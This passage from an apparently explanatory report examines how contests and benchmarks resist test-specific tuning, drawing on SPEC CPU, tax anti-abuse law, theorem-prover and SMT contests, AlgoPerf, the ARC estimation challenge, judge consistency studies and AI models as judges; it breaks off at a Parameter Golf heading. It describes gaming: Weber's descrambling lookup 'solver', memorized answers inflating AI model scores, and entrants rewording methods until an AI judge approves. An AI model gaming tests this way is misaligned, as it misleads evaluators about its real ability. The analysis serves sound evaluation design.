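### Reducing the reward

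SPEC also redesigned the benchmarks so that narrow tuning helps less. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The committee used several inputs for the same program more often, because a trick that suits one input may not help with the others. It avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions. It also increased the number of benchmarks from 43 to 52, which reduces the weight of each.

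The third change, a larger suite, only slightly reduces what a vendor gains by speeding up one program. If one program becomes 2.4 times as fast, the score of a ten-program suite rises by about 9 per cent. In the new integer speed suite, which has 13 programs, the same speedup would raise the score by about 7 per cent. That is still a useful lead for a vendor, so a larger suite can't replace the ban.

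SPEC's preference for programs without a dominant function led it to exclude two programs from a field it considered important. Madhav and colleagues considered llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, which are popular for running AI models on ordinary processors. To make them portable, the committee had to remove code written for particular processors, and both then spent 95 per cent of their time in one inefficient loop. A vendor could have gained a lot by optimizing that loop without helping anyone who used the real programs, so SPEC left both out.

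A large gain on one program doesn't prove that an optimization is a benchmark special. ServeTheHome compared two versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler, on the 2026 benchmarks. The newer version sped up an encryption program by 63 per cent on an Intel system, 90 per cent on an AMD one and 129 per cent on an NVIDIA one, while most of the other integer programs barely changed. ServeTheHome couldn't identify which of LLVM's many improvements was responsible. The change may help other encryption software just as much, which testers could check by compiling that software with both versions.

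### Tax codes with a general anti-abuse provision

Tax legislators have long combined detailed rules with a general provision against abuse. David Weisbach gave an economic argument for this in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Kaplow's analysis suggests leaving rare conduct to a standard. Weisbach points out that under pure rules, rare transactions don't stay rare, because advisers find the ones that are taxed too lightly and sell them to thousands of clients. Legislators who rely only on rules therefore have to cover obscure transactions in advance, and the code grows very long. With an anti-abuse provision, they can write simpler rules for ordinary transactions and leave the unusual ones to the courts.

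The argument applies well to benchmarks. Nobody would build a compiler optimization for one XML converter to serve ordinary customers, but it becomes worthwhile once it raises the published scores of thousands of servers.

The main objection is that a general provision gives officials too much discretion and leaves honest taxpayers unsure of their position. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, has a deliberately high threshold to address this objection. It applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. Under this test, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test, an arrangement that a judge finds unreasonable still stands if somebody else could reasonably defend it.

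The tax authority must prove abuse, and it must first obtain the opinion of an independent advisory panel. The courts must take that opinion into account. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion, much like the fine wine in McBarnet's example. It concluded that the scheme was not a reasonable course of action.

A contest panel that used this test would exclude a method only if no competent specialist could reasonably call it general purpose. It would rarely punish an honest entrant, but it would allow most doubtful tuning. The panel would probably allow the hypothetical 48-byte optimization, whereas SPEC's committee could ban it under criteria C.

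The British provision also has more force than SPEC's general principles had in 2017. It can defeat an arrangement that complies with every specific tax rule, because it is meant to override those rules in cases of abuse. SPEC's principles mostly cover cases that its specific rules don't address. An evaluator who wants a general clause to catch creative compliance has to say that it overrides the specific rules, or entrants will argue that complying with those rules is enough.

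### Whether anti-abuse provisions reduce avoidance

Evidence on this is limited. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in a study of China's general anti-avoidance rule, found that companies avoided less tax after the rule took effect in 2008. But the same reform cut the main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 per cent, which gave many companies less reason to avoid tax. Researchers also can't observe avoidance directly, so they usually infer it from the difference between the profits companies report and the tax they pay, which also has causes other than avoidance.

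Britain's experience is also hard to interpret. Official estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have fallen over the long term, but the government began requiring promoters to disclose avoidance schemes in 2004, and in 2014 it gained the power to demand disputed tax before a case was decided. Each of these measures could explain part of the fall.

American tax history suggests a general doctrine is not enough. Courts had been rejecting transactions without economic substance for decades when sales of corporate tax shelters surged in the 1990s. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code and added a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer hadn't disclosed the transaction. Canada has had a general provision since 1988, and in 2024 its parliament broadened it and added a penalty. Both legislatures evidently thought the earlier versions deterred too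 little.

A general provision thus seems more likely to work if officials can discover and punish the conduct. SPEC's 2017 standard was enough to condemn Intel's optimization, but it didn't keep it out of more than 2,600 published results.

### Safe harbours

A general ban makes entrants cautious about even legitimate methods, and safe harbours can reduce this effect. SPEC attaches several to Test A. Vendors may experiment to find the best compiler options, and this doesn't count as using prior information about the benchmark. Their methods may also check which features a processor has, or exploit mathematical identities, such as that multiplying a number by one leaves it unchanged.

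Entrants will use a safe harbour to the full because it is a precise rule, so the drafter should work out what happens when they do. A vendor could try a million combinations of compiler options, but the options it chooses for the base score have to suit every program in the same language. The options for the peak score don't, but SPEC reports that score separately. These other rules limit the harm the permission can do. Test B works less well as a safe harbour, since a vendor with enough computing time can search for the single program it needs.

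An AI contest could combine the two forms like this:

> Entrants may tune on the published training problems without limit. They may not store answers to test problems or use anything that identifies the test. The panel may exclude any other method, even one that complies with every specific rule, if no competent specialist could reasonably regard it as general purpose. An entrant who did not disclose the method must show that it is general purpose.

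Under the last sentence, an entrant who hides a borderline method has to prove its case, while one who describes the method openly gets the benefit of the double reasonableness test. The clause still works only if somebody discovers the hidden method, which in Intel's case happened only after thousands of results were public.

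## Checking generalization with unseen problems

If an evaluator scores entries on problems the entrants have never seen, a method that works only on the published problems earns no points, even if nobody detects it. The evaluator can also compare each entry's scores on the published and unseen problems, and a panel can consider the difference when it has to interpret a phrase such as "general purpose".

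### How CASC selects its problems

CASC takes its problems from a new version of the TPTP library, which Sutcliffe releases only after the contest has started. Entrants therefore can't have seen the problems added since the previous version. The organizers draw problems at random, using a seed from the panel, but favor new ones for up to half of each category.

The library often has too few new problems to reach that half. Sutcliffe (2025) reports in *The 12th IJCAR Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* that the library-based divisions of the 2024 contest fell far short of it because people had contributed so few new problems.

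CASC also limits near-duplicates, since a prover tuned to one large family of similar problems could otherwise collect a big share of the points. Suppose a category needs 250 problems and four lists of very similar problems each contain plenty of eligible ones. The most that CASC will take from each list is:

250 / (4 + 1) = 50 problems

At least 50 problems then have to come from outside the four lists.

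The difficulty of the selected problems also affects scores. CASC normally leaves out problems that no prover has ever solved, but developers may submit their provers early, and any problem an early version solves can become eligible. In 2024 the main first-order division used 500 problems, 74 of which only an early version of Vampire had solved. Vampire solved 60 of these in the contest, and the runner-up, E, solved 11. After allowing for six problems that favoured other provers, Sutcliffe puts Vampire's net advantage over E at 47 problems, or 9.4 points. That is twice the 4.7-point gap that Bártek and colleagues measured between known and unseen problems. Any entrant could have submitted early, and doing so isn't tuning, but the size of this advantage shows how much a selection rule can affect a score.

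### Disguising the old problems

Because most of its problems are old, CASC disguises them. It removes the comments, shuffles the formulas, and randomly swaps arguments and reverses implications and equations, so that "a = b" may become "b = a". The published steps don't include renaming the functions, so a prover could still recognize a problem by its vocabulary. One division uses problems from the work of a proof assistant's users. CASC leaves these undisguised so that provers can exploit their natural structure, as they would in real use.

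SMT-COMP uses a program called a scrambler, which makes similar changes and also replaces every name with x1, x2 and so on. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) explain in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* that this is meant to stop solvers from identifying problems by their syntax. The random seed combines numbers supplied by the entrants with the opening value of a New York stock index after the deadline, so the organizers can't choose a scrambling that favors a particular entrant.

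*Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* showed that the scrambler in use since 2011 failed to disguise the problems, because it numbered names in the order they appeared in the original file. Anyone with the public library could number the names the same way, sort everything the scrambler had shuffled, and get the same text from the original and the scrambled copy. Weber built a "solver" that did this and looked up the stored answer. It answered all 154,238 problems from the main track of the 2015 contest correctly in 7,729 seconds. A hypothetical solver that matched the fastest real entrant on every problem would have taken 1,721,874 seconds and still run out of time on 482 of them.

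Weber proposed assigning the numbers at random, and proved that matching a problem to its original would then be as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same shape. No known method is fast in every case, but many practical cases are easy. A scrambler that preserves a problem's size and structure also leaves clues, such as the number of additions in the problem, that a cheat could use to narrow the search.

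An honest entrant may lose points because of how a problem was shuffled to disguise it. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, note that small changes to the input often cause large changes in a solver's performance. An evaluator could reduce this effect by averaging over several shuffles of each problem. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, treat scrambling as a way to make comparisons between solvers more robust.

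Disguising problems, even perfectly, only stops solvers from looking up the answers. A solver with settings that suit the whole library will do just as well on a shuffled copy, and SMT-COMP accepts this. In 2026 it took its problems from the previous year's library so that all entrants had the same chance to study them. *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (Schurr, 2026) explains that developers previously had about a month to improve their solvers on new problems, which wasn't enough. SMT-COMP publishes new problems early to encourage tuning, which CASC discourages by keeping its new problems secret.

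### Altered tasks in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf is a contest for training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights as it learns. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, organizes it. Entrants compete to train eight networks to a target quality as fast as possible. Every training algorithm has settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and an entrant could look fast by finding ideal settings for each of the eight tasks.

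MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* forbids settings specific to one task. In one division, entrants supply a single range of settings for all the tasks, and the organizers try five combinations and count the fastest. In the other, the algorithm must do any tuning itself during the timed run. These precise rules don't stop an entrant from choosing the range, or a list of five combinations, to suit the eight known tasks as a group.

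To discourage that, the organizers tested entries on six altered tasks, which they chose after the entries were final. One used a different mathematical function inside the network, and another changed the scale of some starting weights. An entry that failed an altered task also lost its score on the original.

The first round drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rule cancelled nine scores, including one for the organizers' own baseline. The detailed results suggest that few of the nine, if any, reflect tuning to the original task. In eight cases, the algorithm reached the target on the altered task but took more than four times as long as the fastest rival, which the contest counts as failure. Five of those eight were on a single task, predicting the properties of molecules, where one unusually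 fast entry pushed the others past that limit. In the ninth case, the program stopped with an error.

Without the altered tasks, only two entries in the lower half of the ranking would have changed places. The winner of the first division reached the target on all six altered tasks, and without them its lead over the runner-up would have shrunk from 0.071 to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing the altered tasks with one or two ordinary ones. They acknowledge that the prospect of altered tasks may have deterred overfitting, though the results can't show whether it did. Entrants could also tune to the replacements, but finding one range of settings that suits ten different tasks is harder than finding one for eight.

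### Reruns on new instances in the ARC contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems safe, began a contest with AIcrowd in 2026. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entrant's program receives the random weights of a small neural network and has to estimate the network's average output with a limited amount of computation.

In the first phase, the organizers scored every submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. One participant noticed a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and asked whether overfitting to the public networks was allowed. In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organizer didn't forbid it but explained why it wouldn't help a team win a prize. After the phase closed, each team would pick up to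 two submissions, the organizers would rerun them on newly generated networks from the same distribution, and only the rerun would count for prizes.

The limit of two submissions also reduces what a team can gain by trying many variants and keeping the luckiest. The organizers use statistical analysis to choose how many new networks they need to tell close entries apart. A program generates the networks, so the organizers can make as many as the analysis calls for, although running the entries on them still takes computing time.

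The rerun doesn't penalize tuning to this kind of network in general. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* confirms that entrants may train their programs beforehand on outside data about such networks. This tuning fits the task as the organizers have defined it, which is to estimate random networks of a given shape.

AIcrowd still needs bans for conduct that a rerun on new networks can't expose. For example, a program that hides some of its computation from the contest's meter will do equally well on those networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists forbidden ways of hiding computation, such as bringing in compiled code, and also prohibits "any other mechanism having that effect."

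### How large a gap proves something

If the evaluator wants to know whether a particular entrant tuned to the test, the comparison needs more care. Suppose an entrant solves 160 of 200 old problems (80 per cent) and 140 of 200 new ones (70 per cent). The average of the other entrants falls by 3 points, which suggests that the new problems are a little harder. The part of the drop that is peculiar to this entrant is:

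excess drop = (80 − 70) − 3 = 7 points

Scores on two random samples of problems would differ somewhat even if the entrant had never seen any of them. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance differences. If the field's average drop is known exactly, it is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points

The excess drop is about 1.6 standard errors. An honest entrant would do at least this badly about one time in 20, so the result proves little. With about 300 problems of each kind, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the same drop would be two standard errors.

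A drop of two standard errors might justify questioning one entrant whom the panel already suspected, but that threshold is too low if the panel checks everybody. With 23 entrants, as in CASC's 2026 contest, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one would exceed it by luck even if all were honest. Requiring three standard errors cuts that chance to about 3 per cent, but the panel would then need nearly 700 problems of each kind for a 7-point drop to reach the threshold.

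Near-duplicates make the estimate even less precise. If the 200 problems come in 40 families of five, and a prover solves either all or none of each family, the standard error rises from 4.3 points to 9.6. Public libraries can contain many near-duplicates. Weber found that 30,799 of the 196,375 problems in one part of the SMT-COMP library were duplicates except for names and order, and that one problem appeared in 1,499 versions.

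The calculation also assumes that the rest of the field is a fair baseline. If every entrant has tuned to the old problems, they will all drop together, and each one's excess will be close to zero. A better baseline is a program unchanged since before the old problems came out, because its drop can't come from tuning on them. CASC has something close to this, since it automatically enters an old version of the prover Prover9 and the previous year's winners in its unranked division.

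The rules could require any entrant with an excess drop of more than three standard errors to explain it. SPEC requires a 1.75 per cent gain on one outside program, which the vendor chooses. A rule based on the excess drop would be harder to game because the evaluator would choose the new problems.

### Innocent gaps and hidden tuning

A large gap can be statistically significant even if test-specific tuning didn't cause it. New problems may be harder in a way that affects some systems more than others, or they may come from a different field. CASC's 2024 division for problems with arithmetic had ten new problems, all of which required proving that two programs generate the same sequence of integers. One prover, cvc5, solved most of them, and the others struggled. A low score on those ten is some evidence about a prover's ability with integer sequences, but very little evidence about whether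 its developer had tuned it to the old library.

Rebuilt AI benchmarks raise the same difficulty. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but those that did best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones too. A year later, Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were chosen, which made them harder. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

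*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems by altering old questions instead of collecting new ones. It takes problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and changes the variable names and constants in 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models tested, scored 41.9 per cent on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. All the other models' scores fell too, and for ten of them the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Each altered problem has nearly the same structure as its original, so greater difficulty is a less plausible explanation than it was for ImageNet. Memorized answers are a more plausible one, although awkward constants can also make a calculation harder.

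*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, collected recent faults from 93 software projects as an up-to-date alternative to SWE-bench. An agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed about 43 per cent of the faults in a well-known version of SWE-bench and about 19 per cent of the new ones. The new faults were more recent and came mostly from different projects, so the drop reflects changes in subject and difficulty as well as any memorization. Both studies tested models that are now out of date, so their results don't show how far current models' scores would drop.

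The opposite error is to treat a small gap as proof of innocence. A developer who tunes a prover to the general character of TPTP problems will do well on next year's additions if they resemble this year's. A chatbot that spends extra time on exam-format questions will keep its advantage on new questions in that format. In both cases the gap is close to zero, even though the work may not help users with other kinds of problems. To detect this, the evaluator has to use new problems that also differ in format or source, but then more of any drop in score may have innocent causes.

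### What new problems and secrecy cost

If a new problem takes half an hour to write and check, a set of 300 takes 150 hours, however many people enter. In the earlier example, a standard took 20 hours to write and 7 hours per entry to apply, so the total would pass 150 hours at the 19th entry. But the evaluator needs a new set every year, because entrants can tune to problems they have seen. Where a program can generate problems, as in the ARC contest, using new ones clearly takes less time than applying a standard.

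Testing on unseen, altered tasks takes far more resources when each test requires days of computing. Scoring AlgoPerf's first round took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. The altered tasks made up 38 per cent of the time budget, so if actual use followed the budget, they took roughly 18,600 of those hours. The organizers also had to design and program these tasks.

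Asking entrants to supply the problems saves the organizers time but creates a conflict of interest. CASC tried this in 2024 in a division where each entrant submitted ten problems. The organizers expected entrants to choose problems that their own prover could solve and others couldn't. Most picked hard problems that were already in the library, and only two submitted any from outside it. One group entered three related provers, so it could have chosen problems to suit all three. Sutcliffe found no sign that it had, but planned to limit how many problems a group could submit. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for another kind of solver, takes at most 5 per cent of its problems from any one person, according to its *Benchmarks selection*.

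Keeping test problems secret can be unfair, because whoever contributed a problem has already seen it. This is one reason SMT-COMP has long published its eligible problems before each contest. Outsiders also can't check secret problems for mistakes.

Keeping problems secret is easiest when entrants hand over their programs and the evaluator runs them offline. ARC Prize, which is separate from the Alignment Research Center, keeps some of its reasoning puzzles private on the principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in that year's contest, and that the best scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles. A private set still needs a limit on submissions, since scores leak information about the answers. To test a commercial model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the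 questions there. The developer could record them, so the evaluator needs either a contract forbidding this or new questions for the next test.

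## How consistently judges apply a standard

A drop in scores on new problems can justify an inquiry, but a panel still has to decide whether the entrant's method was general purpose. Entrants can plan for that decision only if different panels would probably reach the same one. Nobody seems to have measured how often contest panels agree. The closest evidence concerns criminal judges, nursing-home inspectors, reviewers of research papers and, recently, AI models.

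### Federal sentencing before and after binding guidelines

Before November 1987, US federal judges had wide discretion over sentences, and higher courts could hardly review those sentences. In a 1974 study, 50 judges read identical case files and proposed sentences. For one defendant, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Some of the variation in the study came from judges' different assumptions about parole.

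Congress responded by setting up a commission to write binding guidelines, which were built around a table of 258 boxes. A judge scored the crime and the defendant's criminal record, found the matching box, and normally had to choose a sentence within the range it gave. The top of each range was at most 25 per cent above the bottom.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated the effect from 77,201 real cases in 26 court offices that assigned cases to judges at random. Judges in the same office should therefore receive a similar mix of cases over time, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges. The average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap in months shrank proportionally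 less because sentences got longer.

The guidelines may not have caused the whole drop. They applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, so they didn't cover about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, yet the largest drop came in those years. Congress had also introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. When they left out 1988 and compared the same judges before and after, the drop was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

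In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used data on almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled. In one federal court, the sentences of the more lenient and more severe judges came to differ by more than two years on average in cases without a mandatory minimum. Some of its judges went below the guideline range three or four times as often as before, while others hardly changed. Yang's measure differs from the one in the 1999 study, so the figures can't be compared directly, but differences between judges fell around the time the guidelines became binding and rose after they became advisory.

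The main objection is that binding guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors. If the sentence follows almost automatically from the charge, whoever chooses the charge largely decides the sentence. Prosecutors also controlled one of the main exceptions, a lower sentence for defendants who helped convict others. In 1994 judges granted it in 8.5 per cent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 per cent in eastern Pennsylvania. Comparing judges who receive similar cases can't reveal such differences. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) explains that many other studies miss them too, because they adjust for the recommended sentence, which already reflects the prosecutor's choices.

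Discretion can shift in the same way in a contest. If a precise ban leads to automatic disqualification, the staff member who decides which entries to inspect has much of the power that a panel would have had under a standard. An evaluator who wants consistent outcomes has to check both how staff select cases and how the panel rules on them.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Criminal sentences vary by degree, but a contest panel mostly decides whether an entry remains eligible. When most entries do, two judges will agree on most of them even if neither has any skill.

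Suppose two judges each review 100 entries and reject 10, and they agree on 90. Both must then have rejected the same 5 entries and accepted the same 85, while each rejected 5 that the other accepted. If they had picked their 10 rejections at random, they would still have agreed on 82 entries on average:

expected agreement = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

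kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means that judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. These judges agreed on 90 per cent of entries, but when one rejected an entry, the other also rejected it only half the time. If each had rejected half the entries and they had still agreed on 90 per cent, kappa would have been 0.80.

### Nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States

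*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) argues that vague standards can produce more agreement than precise rules. In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, such as providing a "homelike environment" and respecting residents' dignity. In the United States, most inspectors had to check more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

To test the Australian standards, an experienced nurse inspected each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team independently rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.96 after they discussed their ratings. Even on the "homelike" standard, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes before any discussion.

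The American studies sent two teams to the same homes and compared the breaches they cited.

| State | Homes | Time between inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of all the breaches found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the breaches found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the official team's breaches |

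Braithwaite and Braithwaite give five reasons for the difference. The Australian standards were broad, subjective, and focused on residents, and they came without detailed procedures or random sampling. Much of the explanation depends on how many provisions an inspector can keep in mind. American inspectors often noticed a problem first and then searched for a regulation to cite, so two inspectors who saw the same problem could cite different ones. One team thought a home's food problems were too serious to check in the time available and left them for a specialist. It marked every dietary regulation as met to finish the paperwork. Two weeks later, a dietician found that the home had broken many of them. Australian teams discussed every standard and listed the evidence for and against.

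Subjective standards worked better than expected partly because inspectors asked residents for their views. Inspectors who may disagree about what good food is can still agree on whether residents like what they are served.

The American and Australian figures measure different things. In an invented example, two American teams check the same 500 regulations and each cites 20 breaches, 5 of which are the same. Each team has cited only 25 per cent of the other's breaches, but they agree on 470 of the 500 regulations, or 94 per cent, which is higher than the Australian figure for "homelike". Kappa would be only about 0.22, which is still poor agreement, but comparing 25 per cent with 0.93 exaggerates the contrast.

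The Australian agreement was not just an effect of most homes passing. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the ratings were "met", and the two sides agreed on adverse ratings about as often as on favourable ones. The best American study also looks better on a similar measure. Its independent teams found 84 per cent of the breaches that the state teams cited. It was the only one of the three American studies in which both teams inspected at the same time, as in Australia.

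The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of vagueness from that of the number of provisions. In an earlier American pilot study, nursing-home professionals who rated quality of care on only 11 criteria reached an average reliability of 0.78, so a short list may be what helps most. Training may also have helped, since 93 per cent of Australian nursing directors had taken a course on the standards. The high reliability applies only within each state, and the researchers saw signs of serious inconsistency between states.

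Inspectors can also agree because none of them checks carefully. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, a problem that Australian inspectors missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge this weakness and concede that, with such small samples, their whole hypothesis might be wrong. The study is good evidence that experts can apply a vague standard consistently, but much weaker evidence that vagueness makes them consistent.

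### Two committees for the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, an agreement rate of 74 per cent, with a kappa of about 0.33. They disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

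The conference, by then several times larger, repeated the experiment in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882 papers. The organizers again estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again, which implies a kappa of about 0.35. They also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. Disqualifications could be arbitrary for the same reason if a panel uses them only for the few worst cases and has no clear idea of where those begin.

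A contest panel judging whether a method generalizes could agree more than the NeurIPS committees did, for two reasons. Whether a search strategy helps on new problems is mostly a factual question that the panel can test, whereas paper reviewers weigh originality, importance and clarity, which competent people can reasonably value differently. The panel also doesn't have to fill a fixed number of places, while a conference has to accept some papers and reject others of similar quality.

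But contest panels have disadvantages too. An entrant who has tuned to the test has a reason to hide it, and a panel without scores on new problems has to predict how well an entry will generalize from a description of it. The panel also has to decide how much generalization is enough, which is as much a matter of opinion as a paper's importance. The NeurIPS figures are therefore a reason for caution about expert panels in the same field, but they don't show how often a contest panel would disagree.

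### Human judges under a rule and a standard

Most of this evidence compares different places or periods. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) instead randomly assigned 61 US federal judges to apply either a rule or a standard to the same kind of case. The judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident, and first had to determine which state's law applied. The rule required the law of the state where the accident happened, while the standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The choice of state could determine whether damages were capped.

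The experiment gave at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Spamann and Klerman (2023) found decisions less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules. Many judges awarded full compensation where the law appeared to require a cap. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident, perhaps because it was simpler or more familiar.

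The experiment also varied which law was correct and which party was more sympathetic, so each of the eight versions had only seven or eight of the 61 judges. Only a large effect would have been easy to detect. The result suggests that an evaluator shouldn't expect precise wording alone to make experts agree, but it doesn't show that rules and standards work equally well.

### AI models as judges

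AI models have since decided a similar dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, who wrote the analysis of a legislature's choice between rules and standards. The models applied the law the same way every time and made no mistakes, while human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models followed the rule and the standard equally often, whereas the judges had followed the rule somewhat more often.

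This is an impressive result, but the standard in that case had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct. There is often no such answer to whether a method is "general purpose", at least until somebody tests it on new problems.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave an appeal in a war crimes case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The reverse was true of 31 federal judges who had decided the same case. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

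A contest panel shouldn't favour a popular laboratory, so ignoring sympathy seems to be an advantage there. Posner is less sure that applying the law strictly is a strength in a judge. Law students decided the war crimes case much as the model did, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" An adjudicator who always applies the wording will let through the creative compliance that a standard is supposed to catch.

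A model can also judge consistently and still reach completely different results from another model. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports that when asked for advice on breaking a contract, GPT-5 recommended it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the gap is too large for small measurement errors to explain. An evaluator who chooses one model to rule on entries is therefore partly setting the policy, and should test several models on the same cases first.

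Small changes in presentation also affect judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's judgments in criminal cases. GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker effect, and better prompts didn't reliably remove it. The evaluator can check for this by submitting the same file several times with the documents in a different order each time.

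Even a perfectly consistent model would give entrants a new way to evade the standard, because they could predict its rulings. If the organizers use a public model, entrants can check in advance whether it accepts a method. This helps honest entrants, but dishonest ones can rewrite the description of a bad method until the model approves it. The organizers could make this harder by having the model examine the code and the scores on new problems as well as the entrant's description.

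*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that AI should support human judges rather than replicate them. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a proposal that would apply this to exam marking, which is to have a model mark exams separately and to recheck those where its mark differs sharply from the professor's. A contest panel could use a model as a second reader in the same way, or use it to sort entries for human review, as the triage bot in the Parameter Golf contest did.

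### What improves agreement

Discussion makes participants agree more with one another, but it may not make them agree more with anyone else. The rise from 0.93 to 0.96 in Australia came after the two sides had talked, so it doesn't show that a third team would have agreed with them. In the 1974 sentencing study, some judges had experience of conferring with two colleagues before each sentence, but their sentences were no closer to other judges' than those of judges without that experience. In a 2017 simulation of American grant panels, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more with their own panel after discussion, while different panels agreed less. A contest with several panels should therefore have them discuss some cases together.

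Having to write down its reasons makes a panel consider each part of a standard. Australian inspectors had to list the good and bad points under every standard and explain their ratings to the home's managers. Until 1990 they also had to justify all 31 ratings in a report, which often ran to more than 50 pages. The government then let them group the standards under seven objectives, and the reports shrank to about 10 pages. A panel using unweighted criteria, such as SPEC's subjective ones, could write one sentence of evidence for each and a short paragraph on how it balanced them. Nobody has tested how much this would improve agreement in a contest.

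Worked examples and marking schemes give people a common reference point. Some of the examples should be close calls, because people who agree only on the obvious cases haven't learned where the boundary is. In the exam study, the more structured the marking scheme, the more closely the model matched a particular professor. This is also a limitation, because a detailed scheme passes on its author's preferences along with the standard. In Australia, where nearly all nursing directors had taken the course, their ratings of their own nursing homes matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average.

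A larger panel evens out individual differences. Suppose 30 per cent of specialists would exclude a certain entry. Two specialists chosen at random would disagree about it 42 per cent of the time. Two panels of three, whose members vote independently and decide by majority, would disagree 34 per cent of the time, and two panels of five would disagree 27 per cent of the time. But if specialists are evenly split, two panels will disagree half the time whatever their size. For those entries, the organizers need better evidence or a clearer standard.

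Organizers can measure their own consistency by sending some entries to two panels, as in the NeurIPS experiment. A contest with 23 entries would have too few disqualifications to learn much this way. Such a contest could instead ask both panels to rule on 100 descriptions of past or invented entries, about half of them borderline, and publish the kappa and the cases on which the panels disagreed.

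## Ruling on disputed entries and setting penalties

Even a contest with a consistent panel has to give entrants rulings in time for them to use, and decide what happens to entries that fail. Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran in spring 2026, shows how hard that can be when entries arrive quickly. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions, with hundreds a day at the busiest times. Entrants submitted their code as public proposals (pull requests) on GitHub, so much of the argument about what was legal can still be read there.

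### What Parameter Golf asked for

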